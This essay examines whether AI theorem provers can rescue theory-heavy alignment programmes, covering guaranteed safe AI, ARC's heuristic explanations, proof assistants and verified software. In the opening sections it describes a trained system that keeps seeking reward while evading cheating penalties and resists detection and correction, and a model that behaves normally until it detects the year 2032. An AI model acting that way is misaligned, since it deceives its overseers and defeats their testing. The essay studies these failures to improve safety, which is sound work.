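# AI-automated research and the prospects of theory-heavy alignment programmes

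## Theory-heavy alignment programmes and the argument that AI changes their odds

A theory-heavy alignment programme is research on making advanced AI safe that depends mainly on new mathematics or concepts, and much less on experiments with current models. Some programmes aim for proofs about what an AI system will do. Others look for a mathematical account of what goes on inside a neural network, or for a theory of what an agent is. For years even sympathetic researchers thought these programmes unlikely to finish in time. Supporters now argue that, because AI systems can prove theorems, a handful of people with a great deal of machine help might complete mathematics they could never have completed alone.

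### Alignment, and the limits of testing

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit US research organisation, says this is difficult because machine-learning systems can behave as though they had goals, but people have trouble understanding or controlling those goals. Developers build a modern AI system by adjusting an enormous number of numerical parameters until its outputs score well, rather than by writing a goal into it, and more than one kind of system can score well.

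Paul Christiano, who runs ARC, describes how this can go wrong in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Training in environments that penalise cheating may produce a system that does not cheat, or one that still seeks reward and has become better at avoiding the penalty. Both pass the same tests, and a powerful system of the second kind would have an incentive to stop people from detecting and correcting the problem. Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. His estimate implies that existing methods are more likely than not to be good enough in principle, and he presents ARC's theoretical work as a backup plan.

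Testing also has statistical limits. If a system handles 10,000 randomly chosen inputs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a billion requests a day, that could still mean about 300,000 failures a day. The bound also holds only if the inputs in use resemble those in the test. In a talk on *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No test in an earlier year will catch this unless the testers fake the date.

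In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, David Dalrymple concludes that testing will be too unreliable to certify systems that can find and exploit situations beyond human experience. His favourite illustration comes from the board game Go. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to beat a program considered even stronger than AlphaGo, the system that had defeated the champion Lee Se-dol. He exploited the program's failure to detect when a ring-shaped group of its own stones is about to be captured, a weakness that its record against ordinary opponents had not revealed. Dalrymple concludes that mathematical proof offers a sounder basis for certification. Proof is attractive because it covers every input that its premises allow, including those nobody thought to try.

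### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and colleagues gave the name *guaranteed safe AI* to a family of approaches that share three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The *specification* defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes.

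Suppose, as a toy example, that a program controls the outlet of a reservoir. In the world model, each hour the water rises by an inflow of 0 to 3 centimetres and falls by whatever the program releases. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100. The program releases 3 whenever the level is above 97, and nothing otherwise. The proof has two cases. From 97 or below, an hour's inflow cannot raise the water past 100. From between 97 and 100, the release cancels the largest possible inflow. So a reservoir that starts at or below 100 stays there forever, whatever sequence of inflows the model allows, which no finite amount of testing could establish. But if a storm brings 5 centimetres in an hour, the water can rise from 97 to 102. The proof is still valid, but the world model was wrong to assume that inflow never exceeds 3.

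*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed an earlier and more sweeping version of the idea. It builds on proof-carrying code, a scheme from George Necula's 1998 thesis in which a program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy certain requirements. Tegmark and Omohundro would have chips run only programs that have such a proof, and would put similar locks on drones and DNA synthesisers. They also expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will mostly not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof attached. ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, funded Dalrymple's version by setting up a programme called Safeguarded AI.

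### Proof assistants and the kernel

Both versions require people to rely on proofs that may be far too long for anyone to read, and that AI systems may have written. Proof assistants reduce the risk. A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, Isabelle or Metamath, in which a person or a program writes a proof as code. A small component called the kernel contains the basic rules of the logic and checks that each step follows by one of them. Everything else, including the libraries, the search tools and any language model that suggests the next line, sits outside the kernel, so if a mistake there produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. A kernel can be very small. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a Metamath checker that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

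This works because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 is not a prime number by exhibiting its two factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding them had taken him a very long time, but anyone can confirm them with one multiplication, without having to trust Cole. Mathematicians call such a pair of factors a certificate, meaning an object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence shows that a property holds. A formal proof is also a certificate. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the allowed length, while checking any one of them still takes little computation.

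Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can validate a proof regardless of the "alignment status" of the AI that wrote it, since even a very capable and hostile system cannot prove a falsehood. More precisely, it cannot get a falsehood past a correct kernel running on sound hardware with consistent axioms. People still have to trust the kernel, hardware and axioms, but these are few and stay the same from one proof to the next.

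A kernel cannot check whether the formal statement fits the real situation. It would certify the reservoir proof because the conclusion follows from the premises, even if more than 3 centimetres could flow in or "never above 100" were not what the people downstream need.

### ARC's search for explanations

ARC considers proof too strict a standard for large neural networks. Hilton explains why in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), using an experiment by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of several numbers, then constructed several proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy. One proof checks every possible input, which gives the tightest guarantee but makes the proof very long. At the other extreme, a trivial proof shows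 in almost no space that the accuracy is at least 0%. The interesting proofs lie in between and use some understanding of how the network works. Better understanding allowed shorter proofs of a given guarantee, but the best available guarantee got looser as the proofs got shorter. Hilton argues that this happens because a proof has to allow for the worst case in every interaction between parts of the network, including interactions that have nothing to do with why it works, and these allowances add up.

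ARC's substitute is the *heuristic explanation*. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly distributed, but a sensible estimate is that one tenth of them are zeros, because nobody knows of a pattern that would make the share anything else. A heuristic explanation likewise gives a best estimate by assuming there is no structure beyond what people have pointed out, and later discoveries can overturn that estimate.

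ARC compares explanations by their total surprise in bits, which is the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise it leaves unexplained. Hilton's example is a logic circuit with 8 inputs that always outputs TRUE.

- With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs is a coin flip that happened to come up TRUE, so the total is 256 bits.
- Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which is true three quarters of the time, costs 1 bit and brings the total to about 107.
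- Noticing that the lower half of the circuit is the exact negation of the upper half costs 23 bits and leaves nothing over, since "A or not A" is always true.

This work aims to estimate how often a network will do something terrible without waiting for it to happen. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman imagines a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. It would take around 10<sup>18</sup> random samples to observe it once. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about 3 million samples in all, and multiply the results.

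ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every kind of network. Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs estimates its average output with an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the network itself, some method can use the network's structure to estimate the average at least as accurately in the same time. The explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the network is, but it is meant to be read by an algorithm. Hilton's *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* compares this to the way software tools already verify ordinary programs automatically. ARC would then train the network until the estimated chance of catastrophe is acceptably small.

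The positive results so far are on easier problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of a wide network with random parameters more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. The researchers regard this as part of the "base case", since a random network has not learned anything yet. Trained networks have been harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has fully interpreted. When Hilton's team tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from language models with one to four layers, the best methods that treated the model as a black box beat the methods that used its internals.

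### Agent theory

Agent theory, or agent foundations, is the attempt to define and prove things about agency, goals, abstraction and decision-making in any system, whatever it is made of. The reservoir specification was easy to write because a water level is a number. "The system has no harmful goals" is much harder to specify, and nobody can prove it of any system until somebody has defined mathematically what it means for a system to have a goal. Properties such as "does not manipulate its users" and "lets people correct it" also need mathematical definitions before anyone can prove them.

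Some of the field's mathematics describes idealised reasoners. Solomonoff induction makes predictions by considering every computer program that could have generated the observations so far, giving more weight to shorter programs. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an agent that uses such predictions to pick the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run either exactly. Theorists use them as definitions of ideal behaviour and try to prove what an ideal agent would do, hoping the results will carry over to real systems.

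### Why these programmes counted as long shots

Very few people work on theory-heavy alignment programmes. In September 2026 ARC listed five full-time researchers, including Christiano and Hilton. Dalrymple found that fewer than 0.4% of papers at leading AI conferences even mention mathematical proof or similar formal methods. That figure excludes work that verification specialists publish at their own conferences, but it includes papers unrelated to the safety of advanced AI, so it is a fair sign of how little of the field's effort goes into such programmes.

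Proofs have also been slow to write. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which people verified with what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort". seL4 is tiny compared with the software around it, and no part of it is as hard to describe as a neural network.

Some of the definitions these programmes need do not exist yet. ARC's Mike Winer writes in a 2026 overview of the agenda that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", the word it uses for the estimates it wants. ARC would also like to detect when a model gives a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons, but Winer writes that nobody has turned that hope into a well-defined conjecture, and that he cannot begin to say how the method would work. He thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the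 question of what a model should be aligned *to*. Agent theory, where most of the work is on definitions, is hardly in a better state, since ARC's technical problems are unusually concrete.

The last difficulty is time. If existing methods do fail, Christiano expects that people could gain months or years to find a replacement, but probably not decades. Though he is optimistic about ARC's programme, he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. This estimate already includes help from AI, since ARC's researchers use it extensively and the same post advertises for an "automation lead" to speed that up.

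### The argument that AI changes the odds

Tegmark and Omohundro made the core of the argument in 2023. They reasoned that proving things is a search problem and that AI, which had already mastered other huge searches such as Go, would probably master this one. AI systems have since begun contributing proofs to research mathematics, including some in agent theory. One example is a 2026 post edited by Mikhail Mironov, part of work by a group called AIXI Labs on how Solomonoff induction handles novel events. It credits Cole Wyeth, a human researcher, with formulating the problem and OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol with proving the main theorem. Another OpenAI model wrote most of the appendix proofs, and AI systems drafted the text, which Mironov rewrote.

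Yudhister Kumar gave the clearest recent statement of the case in a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. He expects near-superhuman mathematical AI by the first quarter of 2027, meaning a model that settles almost any well-specified mathematical problem more efficiently than nearly any expert. He thinks AI is improving faster at mathematics than at AI research, and cites median forecasts that put a superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2028. He concludes that there will probably be a period in which people's ability to verify and understand AI systems rigorously grows faster than the ability of those systems to advance AI. How much people can do in this period depends, he argues, on their means of producing specifications, their tools for getting good proofs out of models, and institutions able to turn money into results. He says almost nobody is building the infrastructure to turn more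 than $100 million of computing into mathematics useful for safety. He grants that ordinary methods may be enough if alignment is easy, but argues that guarantees are worth more the harder it is, and that they are becoming easier to obtain.

This argument assumes that theory should help safety in particular, because developers can make AI more capable by trial and error with little theory, whereas a safety method for a very powerful system may have to work the first time. Replies on the forum accepted much of the forecast but disputed whether proofs are what alignment lacks.

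For the argument to go through, whether in Kumar's form or another, five things have to be true.

1. **AI will supply proof work cheaply.** It has to prove new theorems, and also do the less glamorous job of translating ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language, which goes by the name of autoformalization. Otherwise the kernel has nothing to check.
2. **Proof work is a large part of what these programmes lack.** Tegmark and Omohundro think so. Of the four steps to a verified program (discovering the algorithm, specifying the requirement, writing the code, proving it correct), they call the last two the really hard ones. Winer's list of open questions reads differently, since several of them are not yet the kind of thing one could prove.
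3. **The rest can be supplied too.** Someone has to produce the specifications, the world models and the definitions. Tegmark and Omohundro would keep specification in human hands, with AI assistance. If AI helps little here, cheap proofs just move the queue.
4. **All this happens before transformative AI,** that is, before AI changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, which is roughly when the theory would be needed. A gap between mathematical AI and AI that automates AI research has to open, and it has to last long enough for people to use it.
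5. **People can trust the output without already having aligned AI.** For a formal proof the kernel goes most of the way. For a specification or a definition that an AI system has proposed, no kernel exists.

The three families depend on the premises to different degrees. Guaranteed safe AI benefits most from the first and fifth, because its end product is a proof that a machine can check, and the third is its weakest point. Agent theory depends mostly on the second and third. For example, Wyeth had to find the question before GPT-5.6 Sol could answer it. ARC has plenty of well-posed mathematics to give an AI system, and Winer thinks much of it suits people working in parallel. But ARC has replaced proofs with estimates that new evidence can overturn, so it cannot rely on a proof-checking kernel. It would need another way to tell whether an explanation found by an untrusted system leaves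 out the structure that matters.

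## What AI systems can prove and formalize

The first premise, that AI will supply proof work cheaply, covers three abilities. A system can prove a theorem in ordinary mathematical prose, which an expert then has to check. It can also start from a statement that has already been formalized and write a proof in a proof assistant's language, which the assistant's kernel checks. The third ability is autoformalization, which means translating statements or whole proofs from prose into that language. Translating proofs is safer than translating statements, because the kernel will usually reject a mistranslated proof. If the statement is mistranslated, the kernel may certify a proof of a different claim from the one intended.

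### How a model and a proof assistant work together

One of the examples in OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* is a Lean proof that an early theorem-proving model found. The task is to show that if x < 2 and |x − 2| = p, then x − p = 2 − 2p. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which replaces the current goal with easier ones until none are left. The model's proof goes like this:

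1. It claims that |x − 2| = −(x − 2), and cites the library fact that the absolute value of a negative number is its negation. This leaves a small goal, x − 2 < 0.
2. A tactic for linear inequalities gets that goal from x < 2.
3. Replacing |x − 2| with p gives p = −(x − 2), and the same tactic finishes the proof.

Suppose a model had started with |x − 2| = x − 2 instead. The library fact for that case requires x − 2 to be at least 0, which does not follow from x < 2. Lean stops at that line and prints the goal it could not close, 0 ≤ x − 2, along with the available assumptions. The model takes this message as new input, changes the sign and submits again. Most such messages come from the software around the kernel, which checks only the finished proof and decides whether to accept it. No one has to supervise this process, and a wrong attempt uses only computing time. But a failed attempt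 does not show whether the proof was bad or the statement was false, so the model can use a great deal of computing time on something that has no proof.

Developers can also use the verdicts to train models. OpenAI fed each new proof back to its model, and after eight rounds the model could prove 41.2% of miniF2F, a collection of high-school olympiad problems, compared with a previous best of 29.3%. Justin Asher wrote in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that by mid-2025 developers were teaching large language models to write Lean much as people do, checking each step as they go. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues applied the method to open research problems, because language models are too unreliable for such work without it. The leading system on Lean's public leaderboard of hard formalization problems,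 from the company Axiom Math, has solved 264 of them.

### From finding papers to proving theorems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on the site only means he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

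The claims made in 2026 concern research problems. In February a group of mathematicians ran a challenge called First Proof, which gave entrants a week to have AI models solve ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The questions came from the mathematicians' own unpublished work. Harvey's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* (2026) put OpenAI's score at five. In August OpenAI released ten results on long-standing problems, each with a Lean proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens, the units of text companies use to price model use. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's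 *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalize and verify it.

Companies choose which results to announce, so lists that mathematicians drew up beforehand are a fairer test. By August 2026 AI had contributed to three solutions on the well-known lists:

- Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about when polynomials can undo a map made of polynomials. Stephen Smale had put it on his 1998 list of eighteen problems for the next century.
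- Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled Problem 44 on a list of 100 kept by Ben Green, mostly about the additive structure of numbers.
- OpenAI's model Astra settled half of Green's Problem 100 by constructing a kind of group that nobody had been able to exhibit.

This is weak evidence of a speed-up. People were already solving just under two of Green's problems a year between 2019 and 2025, and AI had solved none of the 78 problems on a comparable list in computational geometry. The Erdős list is much longer, and the number of solutions jumped in 2026, with many credited to AI. But the solutions are dated by the papers that Bloom's site cites, a use he warns against, and the rate had already risen in 2024 for unexplained reasons. The number of papers has risen most steeply. Mathematicians posted 377 combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv in January 2026, close to the 2025 monthly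 average of 368, and 743 in July. But AI has also made papers easier to write, so the number of papers is not a reliable measure of the number of discoveries.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute used per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, most of which the model tackled by one fixed procedure. People gave it very little help on individual problems. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a line of the prompt telling the model to resolve the problem and present a full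 solution even if the problem was "open".

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. The model therefore has claimed full or partial solutions for about 9% of all the problems, and full solutions for about 6%. This is far short of Yudhister Kumar's forecast of a model that settles almost any well-specified problem. But the problems had defeated specialists, and the model typically spent a few hours on each.

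Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the average result cost $100 to $1,000, not counting failed attempts. If OpenAI spent as much on each problem the model did not solve, each family of results cost about eleven times more, which would still be little compared with a mathematician's salary. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because the company has not published the failed attempts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks it should, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) similarly complained that, for the ten August results, OpenAI did not say how many problems it had paid for without getting a solution.

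The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros still in question have real part 1/2. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width on either side of that line. The model's 199-page paper proves that no zeros have real part above 7/8. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich saying that a human who did this would get an instant Fields Medal. However, this result did not come from the standard procedure, and people edited the paper for readability. Leech and colleagues presume the model used far more than three hours of computing on it.

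After OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, 719 remained, and it had Lean proofs for the main results of 300 of them (about 42%), according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. Lean coverage is also uneven. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, looked through thirty of the manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

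### How often unchecked proofs are wrong

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two relied on a construction that failed as a result. OpenAI also revised fourteen more to repair proofs or correct statements or citations. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to thezvi.

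The 17 papers in which OpenAI had found problems after one day are about 2.4% of the 722, but that is not a reliable error rate because outsiders had read almost none of the papers by then. Infobae reports that, besides the three withdrawn manuscripts, others needed corrections because flaws had invalidated their conclusions. Sutherland expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the more than half that have no Lean proof. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said OpenAI had published about 50% of the results without full verification.

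The earlier record is no better documented. If OpenAI got five of the ten First Proof problems right in February, then half its attempts were wrong or in doubt, but ten problems are too few to conclude much from. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish on such problems without expert review. For the same reason, the October error rate will stay unknown for some time. Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems on OpenAI's list, expects it to take months to go through the proofs. He adds in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the quality of the write-ups varies wildly.

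Errors matter more when results build on each other. The model's proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions is 62 pages long and depends on two other new results from the same release, neither confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If, for illustration, each of the three papers had a 95% chance of being right and their errors were independent, the whole argument would have about an 86% chance of being right. With twenty such papers, the chance would be about 36%. A theory-heavy alignment programme that let AI systems build lemma upon lemma in prose would face the same compounding risk, with fewer experts to check the results than number theory has.

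### Translating whole bodies of mathematics

Formalizing everything would stop errors from accumulating in this way. Until recently that took too much work, because people had to write the code by hand. In 2026 it became possible within weeks, given a sufficient computing budget.

In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, more than 500 pages long, into Lean. About 30,000 agents running on Claude 4.5 Opus worked in parallel on a shared codebase, using version control to merge their changes. In a week they produced 130,000 lines of code containing 5,900 definitions, theorems and other declarations. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that the computing cost no more than paying a team of human experts to do the same job, and perhaps less.

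A larger project, *Ripple* (2026), formalizes the theory of computing with chemical reactions. It reached about 768,000 lines of Lean in roughly four months, from late March to mid-July, and AI agents wrote essentially all of it. People gave directions and reviewed the results, but for at least two thirds of the code they provided no mathematical input, and the agents worked directly from the research papers. The agents also found gaps in the mathematics they were translating. Some showed up as compile errors and others as explicit counterexamples.

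This second use may matter as much as the first for theory-heavy programmes. A small field with few referees could run its own papers through the process to find gaps in their arguments. This doesn't require proving new theorems, and researchers don't need to trust the system that finds a counterexample because they can check the counterexample themselves.

People still have to read the statements. In *EconCSLib* (2026), a library for research at the intersection of economics and computer science, a person who can read Lean checks that the definitions and theorem statements mean what the paper means, and Lean checks the proof code, which may run to hundreds of thousands of lines. Reading statements is far quicker than reading proofs, but it has to be done carefully.

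### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Another example from the olympiad prover shows how a statement can go wrong. The problem has two functions, f(x) = ax + b and g(x) = bx + a, where a and b are different numbers. Assuming that f(g(x)) − g(f(x)) = b − a, one has to prove that a + b = 0. The formal version that OpenAI gave its model has these hypotheses:

- for every x, f(x) = ax + b
- for every x, f(x) = bx + a
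- a ≠ b
- for every x, f(g(x)) − g(f(x)) = b − a

The second line should define g, but it defines f again. At x = 0, the first two lines give f(0) = b and f(0) = a, so a = b, which contradicts the third line. No numbers and functions therefore satisfy all four hypotheses. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel would accept a proof from these hypotheses that a + b = 0, or that a + b = 7.

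The model's proof depends on the slip. It assumes that the conclusion is false and the other hypotheses hold, then looks for an x where f(x) is not ax + b. At x = 0, the mistyped line gives f(0) = a, which differs from b, so the proof ends without using g. OpenAI presented this as a proof that chains several non-trivial steps of reasoning. Every step is valid, but the model has not solved the intended problem. OpenAI's researchers had collected the statements by hand, so AI translation is not the only source of such mistakes. A reviewer could have caught this one by asking for a single example of a, b, f and g that meets all the hypotheses.

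Other errors leave the hypotheses consistent and are harder to spot. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a system that translated a logic textbook, including the rule that anything proved about an arbitrary object is true of every object. The system's first version left out the textbook's two side conditions on this rule, one of which requires that the proof assume nothing special about the object. Without that condition the rule is unsound, since you could assume that n is odd and conclude that all numbers are odd. Lean accepted the faulty rule because it checks only that a definition is well formed.

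The code can also differ from the paper it accompanies. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and finds that the code often imposes stronger conditions on how fast certain functions may change. Theorems with stronger conditions cover fewer cases, so at least one lemma is weaker in Lean than in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports on a study of this mismatch led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who still thinks the code reflects a genuine solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

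If Hansen is right, the mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants the answer, because the kernel's guarantee covers the final statement and its definitions, whatever route the proof takes. But the code gives no assurance to someone who wants to learn from the paper or use that lemma in other work. This matters for alignment research, where much of the hoped-for benefit is human understanding.

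The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind particle physics, is about whether the theorem answers the question at all. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the theory exists, which is part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. A committee of five physicists at first held back the 1,147-page proof, then released the Lean code and eventually the rest. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem description requires more than the weak kind of existence the model established, including further properties that OpenAI has not proved. He adds in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the assessments of this part of the work mainly check whether the Lean code matches the prose claims. Woit is a fierce critic of the whole episode, but this point rests on a short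 passage in the public problem description. If he is right, the Lean code could match the prose perfectly and the theorem would still not answer the official question.

Some formal statements are much easier to check than others. The statement of the zeta result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library, which many people have relied on for other purposes. Almost any number theorist could check it in an afternoon. A new theory has no such library, so a reviewer has to read all of its new definitions, which nobody has yet tested through use.

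There is also pressure to drop human review. Lean Pool, a collection listed in Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, holds 129 formalization projects with 900,009 lines of code. To let the collection grow faster, its maintainers rely on automatic checks and the judgment of language models instead of the demanding human review that Mathlib requires. The automatic checks can ensure that no proof contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof. The language models have to judge whether a theorem's formal statement matches what its author meant.

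### Who asks the questions

Nearly all the results so far answer questions that people had already asked. Erdős, Smale and Green had written down their problems, the First Proof questions came out of the organisers' research, and the textbook's theorems were in order before any agent started work. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted in August that AI would solve 99% of current questions by the end of 2026, but he expected people to keep asking new ones.

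The model may have posed some of the questions in OpenAI's October release itself. Several mathematicians suspected this because some questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer a question about this from *Scientific American*, Infobae reports. If the mathematicians are right, AI systems can already find good questions within an existing theory. Inventing the concepts for a new theory is a further step, and agent theory needs a great deal of that work.

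One view is that this step will come with scale. In July 2025, a participant in the Lean community's chat thought it not unlikely that AI would far surpass the best human mathematicians within a year or two. The October results made this easier to believe. In Proofs and Prompts, Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, which is to replace a geometric space with an object from a distant branch of mathematics. He found the trick, and two papers that use it, in the model's solutions to two problems that he considers as far apart as problems can be. He calls the solutions deeply creative. Much of what mathematicians mean by having an idea is using a tool where nobody had thought to use it, and on this view, making a new definition takes more of the same ability.

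The opposing view is that solving problems and forming concepts are different abilities. Nicholas Williams, in the same collection, points out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are. The model's own write-up of the zeta result supports him to some extent. Leech and colleagues note that it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, though it also proves a new sieve result. Woit thinks the Yang–Mills material contains few of the new ideas the subject needs. Experts also told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results drew on ideas in the recent literature without properly citing them, so some of the ideas that seemed new were other people's.

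The way these models are trained is a reason to side with Williams for now. A kernel can flag a model's failed proofs thousands of times a day, but it can't detect that a definition is pointless. Supporters of scale could answer that a good definition shortens many proofs, and a computer can measure proof length. That might work in a mature field with hundreds of theorems, but a young field such as agent theory doesn't yet have many proofs to shorten.

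The zeta result complicates both positions. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it a very strong intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Apparently it did not need a breakthrough large enough to settle the hypothesis, so experts' sense of which problems need new concepts is less reliable than it seemed. Some of the mathematics that alignment theorists are waiting for may also need fewer new concepts than they expect, provided that somebody can state it.

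## Formal verification when proofs are cheap

Software engineers have had formal verification tools for decades but have rarely used them, because even when they could state the theorem they wanted, a serious proof took years of expert work. If AI now does that work, many more systems will become practical to verify. Verifying an advanced AI model may still be impractical, since a shortage of labour was never the only obstacle.

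### What a verified kernel used to cost

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the whole machine and keeps other programs apart. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, counts 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The group proved that 7,500 of the C lines do what a detailed specification requires. The proof takes up 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, which would make a stack of paper half a metre high. Verification took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). That is between one and two lines of C per person per working day.

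According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), about nine of those years went into research and reusable tools. Much of the rest went into invariants, which are statements that hold before and after every kernel operation. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. The team proved more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on each other, so a new feature could break proofs throughout the kernel. When the team added interrupts and separate address spaces, re-verifying the kernel took another one and a half to two person-years.

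The first proof of the seL4 kernel let its team rule out whole classes of failure. If the hardware and the unverified code behave as assumed, seL4 cannot crash, run forever or let an attacker write past the end of a piece of memory. That proof also assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, was correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes later proofs that cover the compiled code and the kernel's access controls.

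CompCert, a verified C compiler, took only three person-years. Fisher and her co-authors suggest two reasons. The requirement for a compiler is short, since the compiled program must do what the source program does, but nobody can say concisely what a kernel must do. A compiler also works in a series of passes, each with its own proof, while the parts of a kernel depend on one another. Both of the kernel's difficulties are greater for a neural network.

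### Attacking verified software

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to test whether such proofs hold up against attackers. It hired a Red Team of professional hackers and gave them the source code of several vehicles and six weeks to break in remotely. At the start of the programme, they broke into every vehicle. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

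The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, which was about 80,000 lines long. They proved that the new software was free of memory errors, that it would drop any message without valid credentials, and that any valid message reaching the quadcopter would eventually reach the motors. The Red Team had another six weeks with full documentation and did not break in.

In the next phase the researchers added a camera application running on ordinary, unverified Linux, and used seL4 to isolate it from the flight software. This time the Red Team started with full administrator rights over the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but they could not escape the partition or disturb the flight. The researchers also put the design into a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.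 Later they added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software if the vehicle is about to leave its permitted area.

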